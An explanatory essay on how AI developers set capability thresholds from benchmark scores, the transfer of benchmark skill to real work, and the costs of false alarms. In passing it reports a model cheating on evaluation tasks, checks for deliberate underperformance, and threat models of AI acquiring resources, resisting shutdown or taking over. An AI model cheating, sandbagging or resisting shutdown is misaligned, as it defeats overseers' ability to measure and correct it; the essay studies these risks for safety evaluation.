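# The cost of false alarms when AI danger thresholds assume that benchmark skill transfers fully to the real world

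## Capability thresholds and the gap between benchmarks and real work

A capability threshold is a stated level of dangerous ability at which an AI developer is supposed to add safeguards to a model or hold it back. A typical example is the ability to help an amateur make a biological weapon. Developers test for such abilities mostly with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Benchmark tasks are tidier than real work, so a model can do well on them and still fail at the work itself. A cautious developer can assume that a model can do in the real world whatever it does on a benchmark. Developers who assume this miss few dangers, but they also raise false alarms about models that could not have done the harm. People disagree about how damaging those false alarms are.

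### What a safety framework commits a company to

Capability thresholds appear in safety frameworks, the published policies in which AI developers say which dangers they test for and what they will do if they find them. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, introduced the idea of these frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies with a framework, nine of which set capability thresholds. The dangers that the frameworks cover most often are biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research.

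Instead of capability, a company could base its thresholds on the computing power used in training or on the estimated probability of a disaster. Computing power is easy to measure but is a poor guide to what the model can do. The probability of a disaster is the main concern, but nobody can yet estimate it well. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, treats capability as the compromise between the two. Capability is still "an indirect proxy for risk", in the Forum's words, but it can be measured.

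The thresholds work as if-then rules. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not release a model that reaches the High level until safeguards have reduced the risk enough. If a model reaches the next level, Critical, safeguards must be in place even during development. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed release only if a model's abilities were far enough below the threshold, or if they had passed it and the stronger safeguards were ready. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original version committed Anthropic to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before the next level.

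In August 2026 OpenAI applied its rule to Astra, a model it had not yet released. The Critical threshold for cybersecurity covers a model that can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and build working attacks on them with no human help. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra could do this, so it tightened security, monitored all of Astra's work as an agent, and paused internal uses that fell short of the new controls. This was a precautionary activation, in which a developer adds a threshold's safeguards because it cannot exclude the danger, without having found that the model has reached the threshold. Less than four weeks later, after more tests, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that the model did meet the threshold.

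### Thresholds about harm, tests made of tasks

The Critical threshold is typical in describing real-world events rather than test scores. For chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets its lower threshold at AI that can significantly help people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make or obtain such a weapon and deploy it. OpenAI's equivalent, which METR reproduces, depends on whether a novice with the model gets meaningfully further than a novice with the tools of 2021. This improvement over other available tools is called uplift. In one of Meta's threat scenarios, small groups of low or moderate skill reliably carry out complex laboratory procedures.

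It makes sense to word a threshold in terms of the harm it is meant to prevent. But a company cannot give a dozen chemistry students a model and wait to see whether they build a weapon, so it has to test parts of the task and substitutes for it. According to METR, Anthropic ran trials of how much Claude 3.7 Sonnet helped novices, tested it on automating parts of the work of acquiring a pathogen, and scored it on LAB-Bench, a public set of biology questions.

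Real-world skill is easier to test in cybersecurity, because testers can point a model at real software. InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that, during expert-led tests, GPT-6 Astra found previously unknown flaws in a browser and in the core of an operating system, and built working exploits for them. Such evidence matches the threshold's wording much more closely than a benchmark score does, but nobody can responsibly produce the equivalent for a pandemic virus.

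Companies admit that it takes judgment to decide from benchmark scores whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet say in much detail which evaluations will show this. In February 2026 it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automated AI research. But it wrote in its policy change log that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective assessments than it would like (Anthropic, 2026).

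### Time horizon

It helps to measure performance on benchmarks and on real work in the same unit. The most convenient is the time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) defines it as the length of task, in time a human expert needs, that a model completes with a given success rate, usually 50%.

The METR team behind the measure assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, running from a second to about 30 hours of human work. They timed skilled professionals on most of them and took an average of the successful attempts. Then they had each model try each task about eight times and fitted a curve to the results:

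$$p = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log h - \log t)\big)$$

Here $t$ is the human time for the task, $p$ is the model's chance of success, and $\sigma$ is the S-shaped logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The other two quantities, $\beta$ and $h$, come from the fit. $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. When a task's length equals $h$, the bracket is zero and $\sigma(0)$ is one half, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon. The fitted horizon was 2 seconds for GPT-2 (2019) and about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 (2025). Over those years it doubled roughly every seven months.

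A time horizon measures tasks by how long they take people, and models usually finish them several times faster. A model can also fail at tasks shorter than its horizon. METR's page of current measurements, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and was inconsistent on the rest. The horizon also depends heavily on the success rate required. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons at 80% success were four to six times shorter than at 50%. An attacker who can try again after each failure may care only about the 50% horizon, but one who gets a single chance will want a higher success rate.

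### Messiness

One task in the set, rated at 56 minutes, is to write a script that converts data from one format to another, working out the rules from example files. Everything the model needs is in the folder, a program checks the answer, and a wrong attempt does no harm. The same conversion inside a company might take the same hour of programming, but the job would be much harder if two of the examples contradicted each other, the person who designed the format had left, nobody had said what counts as finished, and a careless first run would overwrite customer records.

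Tasks are messy when they have features such as missing context, unclear goals, no automatic scoring, and costly mistakes. Kwa and colleagues listed 16 such features, including novelty, limited resources, surroundings that change by themselves, and the need to coordinate with others in real time. They gave each task one point for every feature it had. Their longer tasks averaged 3.2 points out of 16, and none scored above 8. They estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Models did worse on the messier tasks than the length of those tasks would predict, though they improved at a similar pace on messy and tidy tasks.

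Missing context changes what a benchmark hour means. The same team timed people fixing some real faults from its own code. In one, a step that draws a plot kept crashing because the program could not find a file. Someone who maintained the code fixed it in 5 minutes, while a skilled contractor who had never seen the code took 81 minutes to produce an equally good fix. OpenAI's o1 model mostly managed it too. Depending on which person it is compared with, o1 did either 5 or 81 minutes of work. Its results and those of the other models fitted the contractors' times better, which suggests reading a benchmark hour as an hour of work by a skilled person who is new to the code. That reading suits some threats, such as a person breaking into an unfamiliar network, but not a threshold like Anthropic's on automated research. One version of that threshold is a model that could replace the company's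 own research staff, who know their code very well.

### The transfer factor

Transfer is the degree to which skill shown on a benchmark carries over to real work. A single number can stand for it:

$$H_{\text{real}} = k \times H_{\text{bench}}$$

$H_{\text{bench}}$ is the horizon measured on the benchmark, $H_{\text{real}}$ is the horizon on real work of the kind the threshold describes, and $k$ is the transfer factor. If $k$ is 1, skill carries over completely. If $k$ is 0.25, a model that handles four-hour tasks on the benchmark handles one-hour tasks in real work. Assuming full transfer means treating $k$ as 1 without knowing its value.

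This is a severe simplification, since surely no single $k$ fits all models and all kinds of work. METR expects horizons in different fields to differ by several orders of magnitude. Both horizons also have to use the same success rate and the same measure of human time, either the contractor's or the maintainer's, or $k$ will reflect a change of units. Still, the simplification makes the disagreement about false alarms easy to state.

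Suppose a developer decides that a model becomes dangerous once it can do real hazardous work that would take an expert 40 hours, and a new model scores 40 hours on the benchmark. If $k$ is 1, the model can do 40 hours of real work and has just reached the threshold. If $k$ is 0.25, it can do only 10 hours. A developer who assumes full transfer raises the alarm in both cases, because the benchmark score is the same. The 40-hour threshold is hypothetical. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and companies mostly don't state their thresholds in hours, although Anthropic once used "tasks taking an expert 2-8 hours" as a marker in its tests of autonomy.

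A developer who assumed a $k$ of 0.25 would read the same score as 10 hours and stay quiet, rightly or wrongly. That gives four possible outcomes, all from one benchmark result:

| $k$ the developer assumes | True $k$ | Real horizon | Developer's verdict | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 40 hours | Threshold reached | Correct alarm |
| 1 | 0.25 | 10 hours | Threshold reached | False alarm |
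| 0.25 | 1 | 40 hours | Not reached | Miss |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 10 hours | Not reached | Correct all-clear |

Assuming full transfer prevents the miss in the table, but other misses are still possible because the true $k$ can be above 1. Testers may fail to draw out everything a model can do (Kwa and colleagues describe their own results as a reasonable lower bound), or an attacker with some skill may achieve more with the model than the model does alone.

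### False alarms and early alarms

Benchmark scores do not stand still, and this complicates the false alarm in the second row. With $k$ at 0.25, the real horizon reaches 40 hours when the benchmark horizon reaches 160. That is two doublings away. In general, for a model that scores right at the line,

$$\text{delay} = \text{doubling time} \times \log_2(1/k)$$

If time horizons double every seven months, the frontier models of the day will reach the danger threshold in real work 14 months after the false alarm. At the faster pace that Kwa and colleagues measured on models from 2024 alone, a doubling every 143 days, the delay is a little over nine months. If $k$ is only 0.05, the delay at seven months per doubling is about two and a half years. These estimates assume that the trend continues and $k$ stays constant. If models improve faster at messy work than at tidy work, $k$ rises and the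 delay shrinks.

An early alarm is a false alarm that becomes true within months because capability keeps rising. There is no sharp line between early alarms and those that stay false for years, but an alarm that takes 14 months to become true barely counts as early. The developer can't tell which kind it is when the alarm is raised, because both start with the same score and the same unknown $k$.

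### Three things an alarm can be

So far, "alarm" has meant only that a developer treats a threshold as reached. The consequences can be internal, public or legal, and the harm from a false alarm depends on which.

The developer can add safeguards of its own, which take time and computing power and sometimes make the model less useful to customers. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports a two-week pause in one kind of training for the company's latest models, and says its expanded monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. The Astra threshold was only part of the reason for these measures, since OpenAI was also responding to a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. If such an alarm turns out to be false, the loss falls mainly on the developer and its users, and the developer can relax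 the controls, although it will not recover the lost weeks.

A company can also publicly claim that the model is dangerous. If the claim proves false, people may discount the company's next warning, and perhaps warnings from others who had no part in the claim. A company can add safeguards without making this claim, or make a weaker one, as OpenAI did when it said only that it could not rule out that Astra was dangerous.

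An alarm can also trigger action by outsiders such as regulators, legislators or other governments. A mistaken rule or restriction can then harm people who had no part in the judgment, including rival developers, and undoing it may take a new political decision. Anthropic's policy now makes a related distinction, listing in separate columns what the company plans to do regardless of what others do and what it recommends for the whole industry but will not promise to follow alone.

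The law has begun to hold companies to the thresholds they set. California's Senate Bill 53, which METR quotes, requires large developers to publish a framework that explains how they set and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk, and to comply with it. When a company sets a threshold in such a framework, it decides when to add its own safeguards and also creates a rule that the state can enforce. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework to show how its practices line up with the Californian law and the European Union's code of practice.

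## The case for assuming full transfer

A developer can assume full transfer without believing in it. The case for doing so is that a false alarm wastes time and money, while a missed danger could kill a great many people. A developer who does not know how much benchmark skill carries over should therefore act as if all of it does.

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, have made some of the bluntest arguments for this kind of caution. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer write that "Evaluations offer a lower bound on capabilities, not an upper bound", and they fault AI companies for barely admitting that a test can miss something. They argue that people in mature industries such as nuclear power assume they have probably overlooked something important and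 leave room for it. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) concludes that security must at least guard against whatever a model has already done in a test, and that evaluations "can indicate the latest point at which action must be taken". On this view, a developer whose model reaches the threshold on a benchmark must act without first debating whether the benchmark was too easy.

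METR also assumes full transfer, but for nearly the opposite reason. Its staff found that AI agents rarely do as well in real settings as on benchmarks, so METR treats a benchmark score as a rough ceiling on real ability. If a model would be safe even at that ceiling, METR can clear it without knowing how far its real ability falls below its score. The MIRI researchers worry that the transfer factor $k$ may be above 1, while METR expects it to be below 1.

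### The rule for a single decision

Suppose a developer has to decide whether to raise an alarm about a model. Let $p$ be the probability that the model is dangerous, $C$ the loss from an alarm, true or false, and $L$ the loss from a miss. Even a true alarm rarely averts all of $L$, since safeguards are imperfect and somebody may steal the model anyway, so let $e$ be the share that it averts.

If the developer stays quiet, the expected loss is $pL$. If the developer raises the alarm, it pays $C$ for certain and still expects to lose $p(1-e)L$. The alarm is the cheaper choice when

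$$C + p(1-e)L < pL, \quad \text{which simplifies to} \quad p > \frac{C}{eL}$$

If $C = 1$, $L = 1000$ and $e = 0.5$, the cutoff is 1/500, or 0.2%. Suppose a developer raises an alarm for each of 1,000 models that sit exactly at the cutoff. On average, two of the models are dangerous and 998 of the alarms are false. The alarms cost 1,000 units, and the two correct ones avert 500 units each, so the developer breaks even although 99.8% of the alarms are false. If each model instead has a 1% chance of being dangerous, an average of 990 alarms are still false, but the 1,000 alarms together avert five times what they cost.

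People who favor assuming full transfer therefore don't treat false alarms as a sign that something has gone wrong. Schools evacuate at every fire bell for much the same reason, although most bells are drills or are set off by burnt toast.

The numbers are illustrative. Nobody knows the ratio of $L$ to $C$ for an engineered pandemic and a delayed product launch, and the cutoff depends heavily on it. If a miss is only 20 times as harmful as an alarm, the cutoff rises from 0.2% to 10%. Poor safeguards also raise it, to 2% if $L$ is 1,000 and $e$ is 0.05. The rule also treats each decision separately, so it leaves out any credibility that a developer loses over repeated alarms.

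Much of the uncertainty in $p$ is uncertainty about $k$. With the hypothetical threshold of 40 hours of real work, a model that scores 40 hours on the benchmark is dangerous if $k$ is at least 1. Under the example's numbers, the developer would have to be 99.8% sure that $k$ is below 1 to justify not raising an alarm. Developers can seldom be that sure about a new model. Companies turned on extra safeguards in 2025 for the same reason, even though they had not found that a model had crossed a threshold. Assuming full transfer saves the developer from arguing over the exact odds when almost any honest estimate would be above the cutoff.

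The same rule can justify a stricter policy. A model that scores 20 hours is dangerous if $k$ is 2 or more, so a developer who sees at least a 1 in 400 chance of that should raise the alarm at 20 hours. The right threshold therefore depends heavily on whether $k$ can be above 1.

### How a benchmark can understate danger

Testers may fail to get the best out of a model. Barnett and Thiergart cite a benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of a common type of software flaw. Researchers on a project called Naptime then improved its scaffolding, the software that supplies a model's tools and manages its work, without changing the model itself. It then exploited 71% of the flaws on a single attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly. A developer who relied on the 5% figure would have badly underestimated the model.

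After the developer has finished testing and released a model, other people can improve its performance and spend more on running it. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) cites tests on a simulated company network in which raising a model's budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the chunks of text it reads and writes) improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. A model that stays below a danger threshold at one budget may therefore cross it at ten times that budget.

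But other tools don't always outperform the ones testers use. METR estimated that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, had a time horizon of less than an hour in scaffolding from Codex, OpenAI's own coding product, compared with 2 hours 42 minutes in METR's usual setup. Testers may also have a version of the model without safety training, or be able to train it further on the dangerous task. Barnett and Thiergart think good testers can probably outdo amateur attackers, though perhaps not governments.

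A model that usually fails can still be dangerous if enough people keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability $q$ and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$1-(1-q)^n$$

If $q$, the chance of success per attempt, is 1%, a hundred attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success, and three hundred give 95%. A small test can easily miss a success rate that low. Even ten failures in a row are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 26%, at 95% confidence. Real attempts are not fully independent, because models fail some tasks no matter how many times they try. Retrying is also much easier against software than in a laboratory, where every failed attempt to grow a virus uses up materials and days of work. The argument from many attempts is therefore stronger for cyberattacks than for biological weapons.

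Releasing a model's weights openly makes all of this worse, because the developer cannot take them back. Attackers then have the same access to the model as the testers, so they can retrain it, remove its safety training and try each new tool as it appears. The developer can no longer add safeguards to the copies if its assessment was wrong. Theft has much the same effect, so even a developer that keeps its weights private depends on its security.

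The evidence can also arrive too late. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that an accurate assessment may become misleading within days or weeks as companies change their systems. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 covered Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models. When METR (2026) published its review of the report's section on automated research in May, Anthropic already had a much stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview. In tests collected by Anterola and colleagues, Opus 4.6 never completed a 32-step attack on the simulated network in ten tries, while Mythos Preview completed it in six out of ten. A trial that takes months may correctly show that a model is harmless but still be a poor guide to the model people are using when the results come out.

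### METR's upper bounds

METR's November 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max shows how an evaluator can apply the cautious assumption. METR wanted to know whether OpenAI's models could become dangerous within the next six months, either by speeding up AI research more than tenfold or by acquiring money and computers for themselves and resisting shutdown.

METR measured the model's 50% time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% range of 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. It then resampled its data many times, each time estimating the model's horizon and the growth rate for OpenAI's models over the preceding years. METR started the projected growth 60 days before the release, in case OpenAI already had an equally capable model in-house. For each future date, it took the 97.5th percentile of the projections.

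The method gave a forecast of 13 hours 25 minutes for April 2026, about twice the roughly six and a half hours that come from doubling the central estimate every four months. METR then added more margin, raising the figure to 20 hours, because other reasonable ways of extrapolating gave different answers.

METR judged that even a model with a 20-hour horizon would not be capable enough to pose either danger. It would still fail at least half the time on software projects that take an expert more than 20 hours, and it would be less reliable still in the real world, where it might have to hide from the police or fraud investigators. METR left the horizon number unchanged and treated the gap between benchmarks and real work as an extra margin of safety. In this case, the worst-case assumption still allowed METR to give an all-clear.

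METR also checked whether its starting figure was too low. It had marked 14 runs as failures because the model cheated, and seven tasks seemed faulty. Counting those runs as successes and dropping those tasks raised the horizon to about 5 hours 15 minutes, with a range up to 17.4 hours, which METR still considered far from worrying. It looked for signs that the model was deliberately underperforming and found none, but called its evidence on this weak. It also relied on unverified assurances from OpenAI, including that OpenAI knew of no evidence contradicting the results.

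The projection assumed no exceptional breakthrough and no unusually large increase in computing power. It covered only OpenAI, so Anthropic's progress could not prove it wrong. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, by May 2026 METR had measured an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, with a range of 8.5 to 55 hours. Anyone who took the 13-hour figure as a ceiling for the whole industry would probably have been wrong within about six months.

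The measurement also showed a practical limit of the method. Only five of METR's 228 tasks took people 16 hours or longer, so the test could hardly distinguish a 20-hour model from a 50-hour one. An evaluator can use a benchmark score as a ceiling on real ability only while the benchmark still has tasks that the model fails. The full title of METR's latest capability report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds far longer tasks and more open-ended ones, such as designing a new AI evaluation. METR's staff found none of the models' designs useful.

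A dispute about Anthropic shows why it matters whether a company uses its best guess or its worst case. In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though by less than a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version of the document. Its central estimate there was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also called it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

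In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models had posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't easily check this. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further, saying that Anthropic's threshold for "dramatic acceleration" looked as if it "has already been crossed" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

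Under the worst-case rule, "plausible" is enough, and in ordinary use the word means a probability far above 0.2%. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, wants companies to honour thresholds "even in cases where you think it 'should not count'". If a company keeps a commitment only when it agrees with the result, outsiders can't rely on the commitment. This is true even if the company is right about the particular model, so it also answers the possible objection that an alarm in July would have done little good because METR also found the danger to be low.

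### Deriving thresholds from expected harm

The decision rule needs a figure for the loss, and company frameworks rarely supply one. Anterola and colleagues propose to start from it. They want a common minimum threshold for all developers, because companies currently use thresholds that outsiders can't compare, and a company with a looser one puts pressure on the rest. For cyberattacks and biological weapons they estimate the harm along each route that an attacker might take:

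$$E[H] = N \times P \times h$$

Here $N$ is the number of attempts a year, $P$ is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and $h$ is the harm from each success. The harm that AI adds is the total across all routes minus the harm that would happen without AI. If criminals make 10,000 attempts a year at some kind of fraud, 1% succeed, and each success costs $1 million, the expected harm is $100 million a year. A model that doubles both the number of attempts and the success rate raises the total to $400 million, adding $300 million.

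A benchmark can help estimate $P$, but it provides almost no information about $N$. Anterola and colleagues therefore multiply the harm by a factor for how the developer releases the model. The factor is 1 for public access through the company's servers, lower for vetted customers, and possibly higher than 1 for open weights. Two models with identical scores can deserve different treatment if they are released differently.

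For cyberattacks, the paper starts from a worldwide cost of about $500 billion a year. Under its central assumptions, a developer would have to cut effective access to about 1.5% of the public level to keep the added harm below $1 billion, one of the amounts California's law uses to define a catastrophe. That implies added harm of roughly $67 billion a year under public access. The paper presents these figures as illustrations. Its values for attack volumes, success rates and the effect of restricted access are guesses, and it compares a yearly total with a legal limit that applies to a single incident.

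The paper's lowest proposed cyber threshold does not depend on the dollar figures. A developer would have to add safeguards once its model completes the whole 32-step network attack at least some of the time, on a fixed budget of 100 million tokens. No model did this before 2026. The paper says that the simulated network does not directly measure success at real cybercrime, but it applies no discount for the difference, so in practice this threshold assumes full transfer.

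The threshold is also more sensitive than the paper suggests. It is met only when the lower end of the Clopper–Pearson confidence interval is above zero, a condition meant to keep one lucky run from triggering the safeguards. But a single success is enough to put the lower end above zero, so one completed attack would trigger the safeguards however many attempts had failed. The condition therefore doesn't guard against a fluke, though a supporter of worst-case assumptions might welcome the added sensitivity.

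Anterola and colleagues conclude that the evidence on biological weapons is too thin to support any number. For automated AI research, they drop expected harm because faster research could make many different dangers worse, and they propose watching for a break in the usual pace of AI progress instead. So far their approach has been more useful for explaining why a threshold matters than for deciding where to set it.

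### If the loss is large enough

The obvious objection to the rule is that a big enough $L$ justifies any alarm. If $L$ is 10 million instead of 1,000, the cutoff falls to one in five million. Hardly anyone could be that sure about any capable model, including ones that people have used for years without disaster. A rule that raises the alarm about every model doesn't help a developer decide which models warrant one. For human extinction, $L$ might be far larger still. Philosophers call a similar problem Pascal's mugging, in which someone can win any argument by threatening a terrible enough outcome, however unlikely.

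One reply is that assuming full transfer is a worst case only in setting $k$ to 1, and otherwise relies on what the model has actually done. A model with a two-hour horizon could do 40 hours of real work only if $k$ were 20, which the assumption rules out. This let METR clear GPT-5.1-Codex-Max even though it was worried about AI taking over the world, which is about as large an $L$ as there is.

The cost of an alarm depends on how the developer responds. In the original example, extra monitoring at a cost of 1 makes sense if the chance of danger is above 0.2%. A complete halt that costs 100 and averts the same share of the loss makes sense only above 20%. A halt may also carry terrible risks, for instance if a less careful rival takes the lead, and the comparison then has a large potential loss on both sides. A very large $L$ therefore supports low-cost precautions more strongly than drastic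 ones.

Collman and colleagues want companies to publish their estimates. They note that NASA often publishes both its estimated chance of catastrophic failure and the level at which it would stop. Once a company publishes $p$ and $L$, critics can challenge an inflated loss as readily as an underestimated probability. Collman and colleagues also accept much of what the objection treats as absurd. They think that superintelligence built with today's understanding would most likely end in disaster, and that developers should halt any approach whose risks exceed its benefits. They would see repeated alarms about the most advanced models as a sign that the rule is working.

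The reply that full transfer relies on what a model has done seems the strongest of these, but it depends on good tests. When a model solves nearly everything on a benchmark, the evaluator learns only a lower bound on its horizon. The score then puts no useful limit on $p$, and the decision rests almost entirely on a guess about $L$. The objection is strong in that case, and the remedy is to build harder tests before models can solve nearly all of the existing ones.

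## The case that false alarms undermine later warnings

The 0.2% cutoff doesn't account for people remembering earlier false alarms. If they do, a developer that raises a false alarm today will get less attention when it raises another alarm later, even though the danger may then be real.

Holden Karnofsky makes the fullest version of this argument in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He worked with METR on the original idea of safety frameworks in 2023 and now works at Anthropic. GovAI notes that he led the 2026 revision of the company's policy, which dropped the implied promise to stop even if other companies did not. He is married to Anthropic's president, so he has a large personal stake in the company carrying on. But he takes the danger seriously. In 2023 he wrote that if very advanced AI came soon, there was a 10% to 90% chance of a world run by misaligned AI (AI with goals its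 makers did not intend) or something about as bad. He also wrote then that he would have the whole world pause if it were up to him.

### The grey zone

Anthropic says in its account of the revision that it hoped its first policy would also influence others. When a model reached an important threshold, the company would add its own safeguards and take its evidence to other developers and governments, which would then act too. This could work only if the company could convince others at about the same time as it became worried itself.

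Karnofsky argues that those two moments can be very far apart. At first, a developer can show that a model is safe because it fails tests that any dangerous model would pass. Once models begin to pass the tests, the developer can no longer make that argument. But a pass doesn't show that the model is dangerous, because the tests are easier than the real work. The developer is then in what Karnofsky calls the "grey zone", where it can't make a good case that the risk is low or persuade many other people that it is high.

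Karnofsky's example is biology. In May 2025 Anthropic turned on stronger safeguards because it could no longer make a good enough case that its models posed little risk. More than nine months later, after a well-funded randomized trial, Karnofsky wrote that the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Anthropic calls this a "zone of ambiguity". Its models pass most of the quick biology tests, and slower studies haven't settled the question. The company concedes that its internal uncertainty makes "a weak external case" for industry-wide action.

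The transfer factor $k$ helps explain why the zone can last so long. Suppose again that a model becomes dangerous at 40 hours of real work, and that the best evidence only narrows $k$ to between 0.25 and 1. Once a model scores 40 hours on the benchmark, the developer can't rule out danger. But it can't demonstrate danger until a model scores 160 hours, which would mean 40 hours of real work even if $k$ were 0.25. The zone therefore lasts 14 months in this example, the time a false alarm takes to come true at the lowest plausible $k$. A developer who assumes full transfer raises the alarm at the start of this period, when its evidence is weakest.

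### Why a lone slowdown would look like crying wolf

If a company in the grey zone stops or slows down on its own, at great cost, people outside will ask for the evidence. The company can truthfully say only that it can't rule out a disaster. Karnofsky thinks most of them would find this unconvincing, and that the slowdown would "mostly be seen as crying wolf".

He also expects rivals to benefit. Some companies are close behind the leaders, and he thinks they would treat another developer's pause as an opportunity that would energize them and probably help them raise money and hire. The company that paused would lose its lead, and he thinks the leader is usually the most believable advocate of a general slowdown. A developer that calls for one after falling behind sounds like a sore loser.

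Karnofsky thinks circumstances that would justify a company pausing alone could plausibly arise, and he says he has a private document about them. But he rejects promising, years ahead, to pause when the company first believes its models are dangerous. He thinks that moment is unlikely to be close to when the company can convince anyone else.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong and is one of Anthropic's harshest critics, partly agrees with him. Habryka wants Anthropic to stop building more powerful models and campaign for a general pause. But in remarks quoted in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he says that stopping because the old policy required it would be a mistake, because it would look as if the company had accidentally committed itself to leaving the race and now wanted to hold everyone else back. Habryka has no interest in defending Anthropic's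 business, so his agreement counts for more than another employee's would.

In 2023, before he joined the company, Karnofsky described a worse outcome. He worried about a partial pause, such as a temporary ban on large training runs that left developers free to improve their algorithms and stockpile chips. If the ban ended because people felt that its supporters had cried wolf, developers could suddenly use everything they had accumulated. He thought progress might then be much faster, and the international race fiercer, than if nobody had paused. Such a false alarm would make the next warning less persuasive and the next danger arrive sooner.

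### Large costs for small gains

Karnofsky wants safety policies to reduce risk as much as possible for each unit of harm to the business. He says he wants this because he thinks policies that ignore that harm end up reducing risk less, not because he values business goals for their own sake.

One reason is that a company's own staff have to carry out its policies. To stop its models from helping with biological weapons, Anthropic needed many teams to cooperate in building filters into live products, keeping them cheap and fast, and dealing with customers whose harmless requests the filters blocked. People will put up with a lot of this work for a goal they believe in, but if they think a requirement is unreasonable, they may satisfy its wording and forget its purpose. Karnofsky calls this "goodharting", after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed that a measure tends to stop working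 once people aim at it. A team that has to write a full safety review for models that nobody considers dangerous will soon copy old reviews instead of assessing each model.

Strict requirements can also misdirect effort. Anthropic's policy led the company to concentrate on preventing the theft of model weights, partly by limiting how much data can leave its systems. Karnofsky thinks the limits were a reasonable bet, but worries that the company neglected many duller fixes that would protect it against a wide range of attacks. The people who do this work are often the ones who care most about safety, so a badly chosen requirement takes up their time.

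He also fears a backlash outside the company. If safety frameworks impose heavy burdens for modest benefits, people may come to dislike the frameworks and then safety work in general. That would also hurt people who never raised a false alarm. This part of his argument is weaker than the rest because the wider backlash is a prediction, whereas he can describe misdirected effort at Anthropic from experience.

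### A rule for repeated alarms

The earlier rule for a single decision can take lost credibility into account. Keep $p$, $C$ and $L$ as they were, and let $e$ now be the share of the loss that an alarm averts when people respond fully. Then add three quantities:

- $q$ is the developer's current credibility, meaning the share of the full response that its alarm would get.
- $d$ is the share of the later response that a false alarm destroys.
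- $m$ is the chance that a real danger of equal size comes along later.

If the model is dangerous, the alarm averts $qeL$, so the expected gain is $p$ times that. The developer pays $C$ either way. With probability $1-p$ the alarm is false and does its damage later. If the later danger arrives, which has probability $m$, the developer's next alarm averts less than it would have, and the shortfall is $d$ times $qeL$. The alarm is worth raising when the gain is larger than the two costs together:

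$$p\,qeL > C + (1-p)\,dm\,qeL$$

Dividing by $qeL$ and collecting the terms in $p$ gives the new cutoff:

$$p > \frac{\frac{C}{qeL} + dm}{1 + dm}$$

Suppose that $C = 1$, $L = 1000$ and $e = 0.5$, as before, and that the developer has full credibility ($q = 1$), a false alarm destroys a tenth of the later response ($d = 0.1$), and the chance of a later danger is 30% ($m = 0.3$). The cutoff then rises from 0.2% to about 3.1%, so a fairly small loss of credibility can make it about 15 times higher. These numbers are only an illustration, and neither Karnofsky nor Anthropic puts the argument in this form.

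The cutoff depends mostly on $d$, as the table shows for two sizes of loss. The other figures stay the same.

| Later response lost per false alarm ($d$) | Cutoff if $L$ is 1,000 | Cutoff if $L$ is 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2% | 0.00002% |
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| 10% | 3.1% | 2.9% |
| 30% | 8.4% | 8.3% |

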